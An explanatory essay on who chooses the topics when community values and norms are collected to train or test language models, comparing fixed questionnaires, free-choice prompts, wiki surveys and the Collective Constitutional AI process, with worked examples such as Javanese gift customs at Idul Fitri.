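# Who chooses the topics when a community's values and norms are collected to train AI

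## Values, norms, informants and the points at which someone chooses the topic

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text from an enormous body of existing writing. Some communities have left little trace in that writing, and a model trained on it knows correspondingly little about them. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2025), in *Culture Cartography*, list some of the consequences: the model makes a less helpful assistant for members of those communities, repeats stereotypes about them more readily and more often breaks their social norms. One remedy is to go to the members and ask. This is elicitation, which means drawing out what people know, value or expect of one another in a form that someone can record. The person who supplies the knowledge is an informant. (The word comes from anthropology and linguistics and has nothing to do with the police.)

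Somebody has to decide what to ask about, and that decision settles a good deal of what the model can later learn.

### Values, norms and topics

A value is something people consider important, and a norm is a shared expectation about how to behave in a situation. According to the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022), whose theory of values many surveys use, values apply across situations, while norms usually concern particular actions, objects or situations. The European Social Survey (2023) makes the same distinction and gives honesty as an example of a value, since it can matter at work, in sport, in politics and among friends. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (Kelly, Westra and Setman, 2025), defines norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for its members in different situations, and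 adds that social pressure typically keeps them in place.

Gift-giving on the Indonesian island of Java shows the difference between a value and a norm. Generosity is a value. At Idul Fitri, the feast that ends Ramadan, elders give children and younger relatives small sums of money, usually as new banknotes in envelopes. If people expect this of elders and would think less of one who came without envelopes, it is a norm. A researcher can ask how much people value generosity without naming an occasion. But norms apply to particular occasions, so a researcher who doesn't mention Idul Fitri probably won't hear about this one.

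The topic distribution of a dataset is the share of its items that falls on each topic. If 200 of 500 answers concern weddings and 5 concern funerals, weddings make up 40% of the dataset and funerals 1%. Salience is how much a topic matters to members of the community. Ziems and colleagues, in their instructions to informants, described such topics as "cherished or important to community members". A topic's share may not match its salience, since weddings, for example, may fill a dataset because they are easy to ask about. Salience also differs from the knowledge gap, which is something that community members know and the model cannot produce. A model may already know about a custom that the whole community cherishes, and every model may fail on an obscure question that interests no one there.

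### How an answer reaches a model

Developers can use an informant's written answer for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. They give the model the question and the answer, and adjust its internal numbers to make it more likely to produce similar answers.

They can also train on preference pairs. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, one marked as preferred, and training makes the preferred response more probable relative to the other. Ziems and colleagues built their pairs in two ways. Informants scored the model's answers from 0 to 3, and when the scores of two answers to the same question differed significantly (t-test, 5% level), the higher-scoring answer became the preferred one. The researchers also treated every answer written by a person as better than any answer written by the model. This assumption is probably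 fair for local customs, but it gives a lot of weight to whatever an informant happened to write.

The remaining use of the informants' answers is as a test set, to check what a model already knows. The same researchers repeatedly prompted models for more examples, up to 100 per question, and measured what share of the informants' answers the models produced.

However developers use the answers, the choice of topics limits what they can train or test. Each preference pair needs a prompt, so a question that nobody asked produces no pairs, although a model may generalise somewhat from related topics. Similarly, if a test set contains no question on Idul Fitri, a model that knows the feast well can get the same score as one that knows nothing about it.

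### Five points at which someone can steer

Ziems and colleagues illustrate their approach with an exchange in which a model generated a question about the customs of giving Christmas presents in Indonesian culture. The informant was Javanese and, like the vast majority of people on Java, Muslim. She used the web tool Culture Explorer to change "Christmas" to "Idul Fitri" and "Indonesian" to "Javanese". The model's updated suggestions included *salam tempel*, envelopes of money, and *parcel Lebaran*, food parcels that families, neighbours or employees exchange. The model could describe these customs well once someone asked about them. Editing the question was one of five points at which she or someone else could have influenced the topic.

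In this case the seed topic, from which a model or a researcher first generates questions, was gifts. The researchers had prepared the list of seeds, which was based indirectly on the anthropologist Donald Brown's catalogue of human universals and also included topics such as wedding practices and sporting events. The tool let the informant replace the seed, but she did not need to. If the list had been fixed and had not included gifts, the dataset would have contained nothing about *salam tempel* unless the custom came up through another topic, such as family. A fixed list that included gifts would not have limited her. Fixed lists can therefore look harmless, because the topics they omit leave no visible gap in the data.

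She intervened by changing the wording of the question. Otherwise, she could have skipped it, guessed, or described what she had seen Christian acquaintances do, leaving the dataset with either a gap or a Muslim's second-hand account of Christmas. Replacing the word "Indonesian" also mattered because Indonesia has more than 600 ethnic groups. If she could have changed only the holiday, the dataset would have recorded a Javanese custom as a national one.

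The candidate responses come next. These are the answers a model offers for people to choose between, rate or edit. If the question had stayed on Christmas, she would have scored answers about Christmas, and her scores would have become preference pairs about Christmas. The responses can cause problems even when the question is good. The training video for informants shows a suggested answer that Indonesians commonly refuse a gift once or twice before accepting it. The narrator corrects it, explaining that the custom belongs to Chinese Indonesians. An informant who could score that answer but not rewrite it would have had to choose between a high mark, endorsing a false generalisation, and a low mark, rejecting a real custom.

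The model can also generate follow-up questions from an answer. In another part of the illustration, it started from an answer about *hantaran*, the gift parcels that Indonesians present at weddings and that professional services now often put together. It generated questions about how people prepared the parcels before such services existed, why families pay for the service and at what other occasions *hantaran* appear. If a question draws five answers and each answer leads to five further questions, one uncorrected question about Christmas leads to 25 more. If the informant could correct the opening question but none of the follow-ups, the record would begin with Idul Fitri, but the model's questions would determine the later topics, perhaps leading to the price of hampers when she would rather have explained which relatives one must visit first.

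Finally, someone decides what to keep. For the fixed questionnaire they used as a comparison, Ziems and colleagues had a model generate a large set of questions, then used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to keep only those about behavioural norms. Such a filter would keep a question about who gives money to whom, but might well remove one about what the feast means to the informant. From the data collected when informants used the tool freely, they kept the answers that informants had written from scratch. If the informant had read the model's description of *salam tempel*, found it correct and left it unchanged, that set would not contain it. This makes sense when the aim is to find knowledge gaps, but it would mislead anyone who later took the topic distribution for a picture of what Javanese people care about. The informant cannot change what is kept, because the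 filtering happens before she starts or after she has finished.

### Where "mixed initiative" comes from

Initiative is the power to decide what comes next in an exchange. In a single-initiative method one party sets the topics, while in a mixed-initiative method the informant and the model can both change them as the work proceeds. The term "mixed-initiative" began in teaching, long before language models.

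Computer-assisted instruction in the 1960s generally used "frames", which were pieces of text, questions and anticipated answers that a teacher had entered in advance. Carbonell (1970), in *AI in CAI*, presented a program called SCHOLAR that worked from a network of facts and concepts instead. SCHOLAR could use the network both to answer a student's questions and to generate its own, so either side could ask and answer questions. Carbonell called this mixed initiative, a term he also used in the title of his doctoral thesis that year, *Mixed-initiative man-computer instructional dialogues*. Carbonell and Collins (1974) add that students could ask SCHOLAR questions or make requests at any time.

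A transcript in *Comparison of Two Teaching Strategies in Computer-Assisted Instruction* (Collins, 1974) shows how far this initiative went. SCHOLAR asked for the capital of Chile, and the student responded by asking for some cities in Chile. SCHOLAR listed eight, starting with Santiago, and invited the student to answer or ask something new. The student typed "Santiago". Interrupting had helped the student answer, but it did not change the lesson's outline. SCHOLAR kept choosing topics by the importance tags already attached to each fact in its database. In Collins's three experiments, with eight high-school students each, the freedom to ask questions added only a little to how much students learned, while a second, deeper pass over the material added far more. The samples were tiny and the tests covered material the program had set out to teach, so the result has limited bearing on cases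 where the person at the keyboard, rather than the program, knows the subject.

In 1999, Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* extended the term from lessons to office software. It set out twelve design principles for programs that act on a user's behalf while letting the user step in. Such programs should, among other things, take account of uncertainty about the user's goals, ask when that uncertainty is important enough, let people start and stop the automation easily, limit the harm from wrong guesses, and let users refine the result. Horvitz's example was LookOut, a program that read an incoming email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and then did nothing, asked, or opened a partly completed appointment.

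The choice rests on a short calculation. Let $b$ be what the user gains if the program acts when help is wanted, compared with its doing nothing, and let $c$ be what the user loses if it acts when help is unwanted. Acting has the higher expected value when the probability that the user wants help exceeds

$$p^*=\frac{c}{b+c}.$$

If a missed opportunity is four times as bad as an unwanted interruption, the threshold is 0.2, so the program should sometimes speak up even when it is probably wrong. The same reasoning suggests that a model's suggestion about Christmas may do little harm if the informant can overwrite it in a second, but $c$ rises steeply if she cannot.

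Ziems and colleagues cite Horvitz and apply the idea to collecting cultural knowledge. They define mixed-initiative elicitation as efficiently guiding members of a cultural group to specify "what cultural competence means to them". By efficiently, they mean that people should not spend their time writing down information that models already contain. Despite the shared name, the relationship between person and program differs from that in the earlier systems. SCHOLAR contained the knowledge that the student was there to acquire, and LookOut was meant to serve the user's own goals. In elicitation, the informant has the knowledge, and the model works partly for the researcher. Ziems and colleagues describe users as guiding the process so that it reflects their cultures, while the model steers it towards the researcher's goals.

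### Control over topics, over answers and over use

Ordinary data collection often gives informants a say over the answers but not the topics. In the comparison condition that Ziems and colleagues call traditional annotation, informants could add up to four answers of their own to each question, and the researchers encouraged them to draw on their most local customs. Informants could not edit the questions, so the Javanese informant could have written what she liked about Christmas but could not have replaced it with another topic.

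Neither kind of control extends to how the data is used later. The informants in this research gave consent, earned $20 an hour and could stop whenever they wished. The researchers removed identifying details, then released the data publicly with their code and models. Publication lets other groups check the work and build on it, but an informant who chose the feast, corrected the question and wrote the whole answer has no practical say over which company trains on it or what product results, so her surest control over use is to leave something out when she writes.

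## Fixed questionnaires: researchers set the topics in advance

In a fixed questionnaire, researchers write the questions before they meet the informants and ask everyone the same ones. An informant can answer, decline or say that a question doesn't apply to her, but she can't replace it with a better one, so the researchers decide which topics come up and how often. Most large social surveys work this way, and AI researchers have borrowed the method and often the questions too.

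### Why everyone gets the same questions

Researchers set the topics in advance mainly so that they can compare communities. Suppose they ask people in Java and in Sweden whether a guest may refuse a second helping. If the translation is sound, different answers are evidence that the two places differ. If the Javanese informants had instead chosen to talk about Idul Fitri and the Swedes about queueing, the researchers would have learned something about each place, but not how the two differ on either subject.

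Identical questions also let researchers correct for a lopsided sample. Say that half of a population lives in cities, but city people make up 80 of 100 respondents. Of these, 40% say that elders must give money at the feast, against 70% of the villagers. The raw figure is 46%. Weighting replaces each group's share of the sample with its share of the population, $P_g$, and applies it to the group's average answer, $\bar{y}_g$:

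$$\hat{y}=\sum_g P_g\,\bar{y}_g=0.5\times 0.40+0.5\times 0.70=0.55.$$

The calculation needs each group's average on the same question, so it fails if the villagers chose to discuss something else. It also can't make up for missing questions.

Repeating a questionnaire years later shows how people's answers have changed, as long as the questions stay the same. The World Values Survey has measured people's beliefs across many countries in this way since 1981.

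### Where the topics come from

Researchers can take the topics from a theory. The European Social Survey's questions on human values follow Schwartz's theory, which names ten basic values, so respondents describe themselves only in terms of those ten.

Researchers can save money by taking questions from earlier surveys. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) does this to find out whose opinions a model's answers resemble. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions, of which 2,203 come from the Global Attitudes surveys of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and 353 from the World Values Survey. The surveys were based on serious social science, people around the world had already answered them, and multiple-choice answers are easy to score.

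For each question $q$, the researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the options, $P_m$, with the shares of a country's respondents who chose them, $P_c$. They then averaged over the $n$ questions:

$$S_{mc}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n}\Bigl(1-\mathrm{JSD}\bigl(P_m(q),P_c(q)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. The one model tested, from Anthropic, gave answers closest to those from the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave a strong economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose it.

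Every question counts equally in that average, so topics with more questions have more influence on the score. Pew's questions make up 86% of the dataset and cover subjects such as politics, media, technology, religion and race. Some researchers also train models on survey answers, which builds the imbalance into the model. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that nobody designed the surveys for testing models, and that a national average hides disagreement within the country.

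Anthropologists have a master list, the *Outline of Cultural Materials*, which sorts cultural knowledge into more than 90 major categories and 700 subcategories. *Common to Whom?* (Madhusudan, More and colleagues, 2026) used it to build INDICA, a test of everyday cultural knowledge in five regions of India. The researchers picked 8 domains, such as food, finance and festivals, and 18 of the outline's subcategories. GPT-4 proposed 8 to 10 topics for each subcategory, and the researchers kept 2 to 4 of them, for a total of 39. They wrote a few sample questions per topic, had GPT-4 generate more, and edited the results down to 611. The outline, the researchers and GPT-4 had therefore all shaped the list before any of the 25 informants, five per region, saw it. Each topic also had to support at least 15 distinct questions, which makes sense for a large test but favours broad topics over important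 customs that a few questions could cover.

An answer counted as a region's answer if at least four of its five informants gave it. All five regions had such an answer on 132 questions, and their answers agreed on 52 of these (39.4%). Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that cultural common sense in India is mostly regional. This is plausible, but the percentage depends on which questions were asked. Across all questions in a domain, including those on which some region had no agreed answer, the five regions agreed on 22.6% for traffic and transport and 1.8% for festivals and rituals. Festivals and rituals was also the largest domain, with 109 of the 515 questions in the final dataset. With more questions about traffic and fewer about festivals, India would have looked more uniform.

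*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests everyday knowledge in 16 countries and regions. The researchers chose six categories (food, sports, family, education, work life, and holidays and leisure) and asked at least two native annotators per place for 10 to 15 questions in each. They then removed duplicates and any question that could apply to only one place, and turned the rest into 500 templates with a slot for the country's name, including one about a common snack for preschool children. Annotators in all 16 places, normally five per question, answered the full set. As a result, the researchers could report that models averaged 79.22% on the United States in English and 12.18% on Ethiopia in Amharic.

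The filter was necessary for comparison, but it also removed much of what only those annotators could have contributed. It would probably have removed a question that mentioned *salam tempel* by name. A question about Idul Fitri might have survived, since several of the 16 places celebrate it. The researchers would then have excluded it from the multiple-choice version, where they dropped a question if even one country's annotations included "not applicable to our culture".

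The common list also fitted some places worse than others. Annotators in Northern Nigeria gave an average of 1.91 "I don't know" responses per question, compared with 0.42 in South Korea. Annotators gave this answer more often for sports and holidays, probably because some of these are little known in some places, as Myung and colleagues suggest.

The multiple-choice version also has a rather different topic distribution from the 500 templates. Family questions make up 12.6% of the templates but only 1.4% of the multiple-choice items for Iran (50 of 3,699). Holidays and leisure make up 58% of the Iran items, so a single score for Iran mostly reflects those topics. The shift looks like a by-product of how the items were constructed, because one template can yield many items with different wrong answers, and some templates yielded far more than others.

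*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended BLEnD to 17 more pairs of language and culture, including Basque, Irish and Tagalog, by translating or adapting the original questions. The new informants supplied only answers. They could mark a question as not applying to their culture, as a Bulgarian might with one about the Mid-Autumn Festival, but they couldn't replace it with a relevant one. The shared questions do make it easier to compare a model's performance across cultures. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 85.2% on short-answer questions about Singapore in English and 31.2% on those about Morocco in Arabic.

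A published list of questions becomes less useful over time because models may train on it. Two teams got perfect scores on the older short-answer questions for China, and Ousidhoum and colleagues think it plausible that some newer models had trained on them. Researchers who want to track models over time must therefore choose between keeping questions that models may have memorised and replacing them, which means new scores can't be compared directly with old ones.

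### OpenAI's collective alignment study

Companies that build models also set topics. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI reports asking about 1,000 people in 19 countries how its models should behave and comparing their views with its Model Spec, which describes the behaviour it intends. Participants saw between 5 and 20 prompts that the company had selected, ranked four possible responses to each and explained their choices. They also rated ready-made criteria for a good response and could add their own. They did not have to read the Spec.

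Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) later explained in *CoVal* that the prompts were synthetic, written as if by a hypothetical user. OpenAI seeded them with realistic scenarios covering 12 principles of the Spec on which people's values might plausibly differ, including "Uphold fairness", "Be empathetic" and "Don't respond with erotica or gore".

The topics thus came from the document under review. A participant who thought the Spec was wrong about erotica could show it in her rankings, but if her main worry was a subject the Spec doesn't mention, she had no prompt where she could express it. Her own criteria wouldn't have helped much, since they applied only to the prompt in front of her and no other participant saw or rated them.

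OpenAI found that participants agreed about 80% of the time with a model that ranked the same responses by applying the Spec. Because the questions covered subjects for which the company already had a principle, this result doesn't show whether the Spec covers what people care about. OpenAI acknowledges that the prompts it selected "shaped the feedback", and Hitzig and colleagues add that the ready-made criteria may have anchored people's answers. Still, the method had a decent rationale, since the Spec is long and rankings of concrete responses probably reveal more of someone's detailed views than comments on a policy document would.

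### How a list changes the answers

Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott measured how a list of possible answers affects survey responses in *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion* (*Science*, 1987). They randomly split an American sample in half. Interviewers asked one half an open question about the most important problem facing the country. They asked the other half the same question but listed four problems that people rarely volunteer: the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion and pollution. They told this second group that they could name a different problem.

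When the question was open, 2.4% of people named one of the four listed answers. With the list in front of them, 60% did, even though they had an explicit invitation to name something else. The share naming the quality of public schools rose from about 1% to 32%.

People who answer a fixed questionnaire about their culture are in a similar position, but they usually get no such invitation. The share of their answers that concerns weddings is therefore a poor guide to how much weddings matter to them. In a 2008 book quoted by the political science site Good Authority, Schuman made the general point that people forget answers are "also shaped by the questions we ask".

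The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) notes that people name fewer problems when they are given a list of options, and that open questions are good for finding out what is on people's minds. In *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, Geer (1991) tested whether open questions have this advantage and found in an experiment that the answers do, on balance, reflect respondents' important concerns. Geer also points out that closed questions became dominant because open answers are difficult and expensive to code, not because open questions had been shown to measure opinion badly.

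Open questions can miss topics too. Schuman and Scott also asked people to name the most important national or world event or change of the past 50 years. Barely 1% mentioned the invention of the computer unprompted, but about 30% chose it from a list. Presumably the people who got the open question took it to be about wars and assassinations. So a topic that informants leave out when they choose freely may still matter to them.

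### Categories from outside and from inside

Anthropologists distinguish between etic categories, which an observer uses to describe any society, and emic categories, which the members of a society use themselves. The linguist Kenneth Pike coined both words in the 1950s from "phonetic" and "phonemic". Phonetics describes speech sounds in terms that suit any language, while phonemics describes the differences that matter to speakers of one language. English speakers hardly notice that the *p* in "pin" is followed by a puff of air and the *p* in "spin" is not. In Hindi, the same difference can change the meaning of a word.

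"Gifts" is an etic topic, one that a researcher could use in Java, Sweden or Peru. At Idul Fitri, Javanese Muslims visit relatives, ask their forgiveness and hand out envelopes of money, and they may well think of all this as one thing, *Lebaran*, the local name for the feast. A researcher working from a preset outline would probably file the visits under hospitality, the apologies under religion and the envelopes under gifts. Each entry could be accurate, but the dataset would not record that they belong together. A model trained on it might explain the envelopes correctly and still advise someone to skip the visit and send the money by bank transfer.

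This limitation comes from the need to compare communities, not from a mistake. *Lebaran* has no counterpart in Peru, so a researcher who wants to compare Indonesia and Peru has to use categories from outside the communities.

### What a common grid can show

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) is perhaps the best recent argument for accepting that drawback. Its human data came from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, which combined 15 behaviours, such as talking, kissing and reading a newspaper, with 10 situations to make 150 scenarios. Between July 2023 and May 2024, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate the scenarios were on a six-point scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

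The researchers asked four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) to estimate each society's average rating of every scenario. For each scenario $s$, they divided the spread of the estimates across societies by the spread of the real averages, using the standard deviation (SD) as the measure:

$$C_s=\frac{\mathrm{SD}(\text{model's estimates across societies})}{\mathrm{SD}(\text{survey averages across societies})}.$$

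A ratio of 1 would mean that a model makes societies differ as much as they did in the survey. Averaged over the 150 scenarios, the ratio was between 0.43 and 0.49, depending on the model, so the models understated the differences by more than half. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter, with a correlation between estimates and survey averages across societies of 0.23 to 0.33 for the average scenario. Asking in the local language helped modestly. None of the models, whether prompted in English or Arabic, reproduced the difference between people in Algeria and Saudi Arabia, who had answered the same Arabic questionnaire.

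Researchers could not have calculated these two numbers if informants had picked their own scenarios, because both require ratings of the same scenario from many societies, and few scenarios would have been rated in more than a handful of places. Locally chosen questions could show that a model gets Java wrong, but not that it gets 90 societies wrong in the same direction, by making them too alike. Researchers can also use the grid to track change, since it shares 120 scenarios and 26 societies with a survey from 2000–2003.

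A list can also raise topics that informants take for granted. Hardly anyone describing what their community cherishes would begin with the rules about reading a newspaper, but talking and reading a newspaper are among the behaviours on which the models were worst at telling societies apart. Informants who chose their own topics would probably never have revealed this weakness.

The models did better on kissing and flirting, which some informants would rather not bring up. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar, giving models more to learn from, but they call this provisional because the study covered only 15 behaviours. A questionnaire can help with awkward subjects because everyone is asked about them and nobody has to raise them. But researchers did not ask about kissing and flirting in every society, and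 where they did, people who found the questions improper may have given a respectable answer instead of a true one.

The survey used convenience samples, which is a weakness. On average, 70% of respondents were students, and the average age was 28. Eriksson and colleagues found that the averages for students alone correlated at 0.98 with those for all respondents, but this is only limited reassurance because most respondents were students. Three values measured in the same survey, including belief in God, correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 with nationally representative data, which is better evidence. The finding that models compress differences seems fairly safe, but the exact ranking of societies on a topic such as flirting deserves more caution.

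AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), who wrote *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, would probably still object to this format. They reviewed 20 hand-picked cultural benchmarks and described six recurring faults. Several benchmarks treat countries as cultures, for instance, and many let a few annotators represent a whole group. They criticize seven for reducing moral judgment to rating scales or yes-or-no answers, which they argue leave out the context, narrative and history that moral life depends on. The Re3Culture project gives their argument some support, since it found that questionnaire answers poorly predict people's judgments in concrete situations.

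Only part of this objection applies to the grid of everyday norms. Respondents rated each behaviour in a specific situation, so nobody had to rate talking in general, and the six-point scale allowed for degrees. But the items still leave out who is present and what has just happened between them, and averaging the ratings hides the people who disagree. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that surveys lose some nuance in allowing large-scale comparison across populations and models. That loss seems acceptable for measuring how far models flatten the differences between 90 societies, but probably not for teaching a model how to behave at a Javanese family gathering.

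None of the six faults is that researchers chose the topics, but AlKhamissi and colleagues address this among the remedies. They recommend emic evaluation, which means consulting community members while constructing the scenarios and defining the categories together with them. Consultation may not be enough by itself. In BLEnD, for example, annotators wrote questions about their own countries, but the researchers then deleted the ones that applied nowhere else.

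## Community members choose the topics

Researchers who don't want to impose their own topics can let community members choose them. How much freedom the members have depends on what they start from. A person given an empty text box can raise anything she likes. Someone adding to a list has already read what other people suggested, and someone choosing from a pool of prepared questions can only raise what somebody else has put there.

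### An empty text box

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) let participants choose their topics almost freely in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023 they paid 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk to language models and rate the replies. They asked each person for six conversations, two under each of three instructions. The "unguided" instruction allowed any subject. The "values guided" instruction asked for a subject that was important to the participant or represented their values, and the "controversy guided" instruction asked for one that people in their community, culture or country would disagree about. Participants wrote all 8,011 opening prompts themselves.

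To find out which topics people had chosen, the researchers used software to group opening prompts with similar meanings. About 70% of the prompts fell into 22 clusters, and the rest were too scattered to group. Job searches accounted for 448 prompts, religion and spirituality for 441, elections and political parties for 401, and recipes for 360. Other clusters covered relationships, popular culture, travel, pets, abortion, climate change, racism and the weather.

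An over-representation factor shows whether a group took up a topic more often than its numbers would suggest:

$$\text{over-representation}_{g,t}=\frac{N_{g,t}/N_t}{b_g}.$$

$N_{g,t}$ is the number of prompts on topic $t$ from group $g$, $N_t$ is the total number of prompts on that topic, and $b_g$ is the group's share of the whole sample. A factor of 1 means that the group raised the topic about as often as chance would predict. Non-binary people made up 2% of the sample and wrote 14 of the 286 prompts on gender and LGBTQ+ identity, or 4.9%, so their factor is 4.9 ÷ 2, or about 2.4. Women made up 48% of the sample and wrote 168 of these prompts, which gives a factor of 1.2. The factor for non-binary people is rough because the 2% is rounded. Although they raised the topic more often than chance would predict, they wrote only about one in twenty of the prompts on it.

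The factor can be misleading when characteristics overlap. Of the participants from the Middle East, 94% were from Israel and 57% were Jewish, so their interest in the Israel–Palestine conflict could reflect region, nationality or religion. Kirk and colleagues also ran a regression for each topic to estimate the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. Of the 638 coefficients for gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion, 73 (11.4%) were significant at the 99% level, compared with about six expected by chance. People aged 55 and over were more likely than those under 25 to bring up elections and travel, and less likely to bring up relationships or job searches. Black participants raised climate change less often than White participants did, and people from almost every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did.

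Participants' backgrounds weakly predicted which topics they chose. Regressions on both background and the instruction participants were given explained an average of only 3% of the variation in topic choice.

The instruction had a more consistent effect than personal characteristics. Of the 44 coefficients for the instructions, 37 were significant, compared with 73 of the 638 for personal characteristics. This comparison slightly favors the instructions, because each covered about a third of the conversations, while some groups had only a few dozen members, which made real differences harder to detect. Climate change was the only topic on which the instruction made no significant difference.

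The wording may explain part of this. The values-guided instruction ended by suggesting work, religion, family and relationships, politics or culture. The topics associated with it were relationships, job searches and religion, which match the first three suggestions. Schuman and Scott's respondents had likewise tended to choose the four problems on the interviewer's list. Nobody ran the instruction without its examples, so the size of their effect is unknown, but researchers who believe they have left the topic open may well have set it by suggesting examples.

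The news also influenced which topics people chose. The researchers began collecting on 22 November 2023, about six weeks after Hamas's attack on Israel, and 320 prompts concerned the Israel–Palestine conflict, compared with 131 on immigration. That ratio is not a reliable measure of what people value over time. Each person had only six conversations, so every prompt about a subject in the news took the place of one about something else. Greetings such as "Hello, how are you?" also took up as many prompts as immigration did.

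Things that members take for granted also tend to be missing, because people mostly ask a chatbot for things they don't already know. A Javanese Muslim who has handed out envelopes at Idul Fitri every year has no reason to ask a model how to do it. The cluster on holiday celebrations had fewer than 100 prompts, and some of these only asked for things like Halloween costume ideas and craft projects.

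Free choice also makes the answers hard to compare. Fourteen participants, half of them religious and half not, typed "Does God exist?" in almost identical words, but apart from greetings, no set of near-identical prompts was larger. In the survey of everyday norms, by contrast, thousands of people rated the same scenarios. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that free choice complicates controlled experiments and limits statistical power. The choice of subject also affected which models ranked highest. Zephyr, a small open model, ranked highly in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, while the reverse was true of Claude 2.

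### A list that participants extend

A participant can raise a topic in an empty text box, but the other participants aren't asked whether it matters to them too. *Wiki surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2012) proposed a way to find out, modelled on Wikipedia, in which respondents write part of the questionnaire.

Their website, All Our Ideas, shows everyone the same question, with two possible answers at a time. The respondent picks one or says she can't decide, then sees another pair, and she can continue for as long as she likes. She can also add an answer of her own at any point, and the site shows it to later respondents once the survey's owner has approved it. By contrast, nobody else votes on what a person writes in the "other" box on an ordinary form, and people tend to ignore such boxes when there is a list to choose from. Salganik and Levy cite an experiment on what people value in a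 job, in which nearly 60% of those who got an open question gave an answer outside the researchers' five options. Virtually everyone who saw the five options chose one of them.

Each idea gets a score from 0 to 100, which is the estimated chance that it would beat a randomly chosen rival in the eyes of a randomly chosen respondent. The website uses a quick version, where $w$ is the number of contests the idea has won and $l$ the number it has lost:

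$$\text{score}=\frac{w+1}{(w+1)+(l+1)}\times 100.$$

An idea with 59 wins and 39 losses scores 60, and a new idea with no votes starts at 50. Ideas added later have had less time to collect votes, so the site shows pairs with few votes more often. Otherwise, scores for participants' ideas, which are potentially the most interesting, would be less reliable than scores for the owner's original ideas.

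The New York City Mayor's Office used the site from October 2010 to January 2011 to ask residents how to make the city greener. It began with 25 ideas of its own, called seeds. The 1,436 respondents proposed 464 more, and the office accepted 244 of them. Eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas came from respondents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, ran a similar survey on education with 60 seeds. It accepted 231 of 534 proposals, and respondents supplied seven of the top ten ideas.

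Respondents had supplied 91% of the ideas in New York and 81% at the OECD, so their ideas would have taken about nine of the top ten places in New York and eight at the OECD if they had been exactly as popular as the seeds. On average, respondents' ideas scored lower than the seeds. Salganik and Levy explain their success at the top by noting that there were many more of them and that their scores varied more widely, from terrible to excellent. A researcher who wants to discover the few topics that matter most to a community should therefore probably let members add to the list, and should expect many of the additions to be unpopular.

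The winning ideas were useful partly for their wording. The top one in New York called for a ban on fracking in the area that supplies the city's drinking water. Officials said they would have written something more general about protecting the watershed. Another popular proposal was to plug ships into the electricity grid so they needn't run their engines in port. Different staff handled energy and freight, which may be why the office's own list didn't include the idea. A fixed questionnaire could miss *Lebaran* in the same way, because the custom doesn't belong to a single topic.

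Respondents had limited control, though. They could add answers but couldn't change the question, and the survey owners rejected about half of the proposed answers as duplicate or inappropriate. A few enthusiasts also submitted many of the answers. In New York, nearly half of the contributed answers would have been lost if each person could have added only one, although staff had uploaded some of these in bulk after public meetings. Neither survey used a random sample, so the scores describe only the people who took part.

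### A constitution from the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that works on public input into AI, used a similar method to train a language model. They asked 1,002 American adults, a sample that matched the population on age, gender, income and region, what rules a chatbot should follow (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). They left out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because such people had tended to submit nonsense in a pilot.

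The method builds on Constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles, called a constitution. During training, a model compares two responses to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle, and these choices serve as preference pairs.

The researchers supplied 21 seed statements, seven of which came from the constitution that Anthropic already used. In pilots without seeds, participants were often confused and proposed things that were out of scope. In the final version, people also had to vote on at least 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before they could add one. This reduced duplicates, but it meant that even the earliest participants had read the researchers' examples before they wrote anything.

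Participants contributed 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after moderation. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything they considered irrelevant. For example, they judged a statement that the AI should report illegal activity irrelevant because changing the constitution could not make the model do this. The technical reason is sound, but it meant that a topic somebody cared about was dropped before the constitution was written.

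Software then sorted the voters into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. Each statement $s$ got a score called group-aware consensus (GAC), which multiplies together the shares of the groups that agreed with it:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s).$$

If 95% of one group and 80% of the other agree with a statement, its score is 0.76. If 98% and 60% agree, it is 0.59. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the first statement would get in. If the first group were twice as large as the other, about 85% of all voters would support the excluded statement. The researchers chose that cut-off only because it gave the public's constitution 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's, which they thought would make the training more likely to succeed.

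A large enough opinion group can block a statement that most people like, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a 2026 article on AI and law, is only partly right to describe the process as a kind of majority rule. This protection covers only the groups that the software finds, so a minority scattered across both groups has no veto. The rule also removes subjects that divide people. One seed statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Both failed, so the finished constitution does not address a question that participants plainly had views about.

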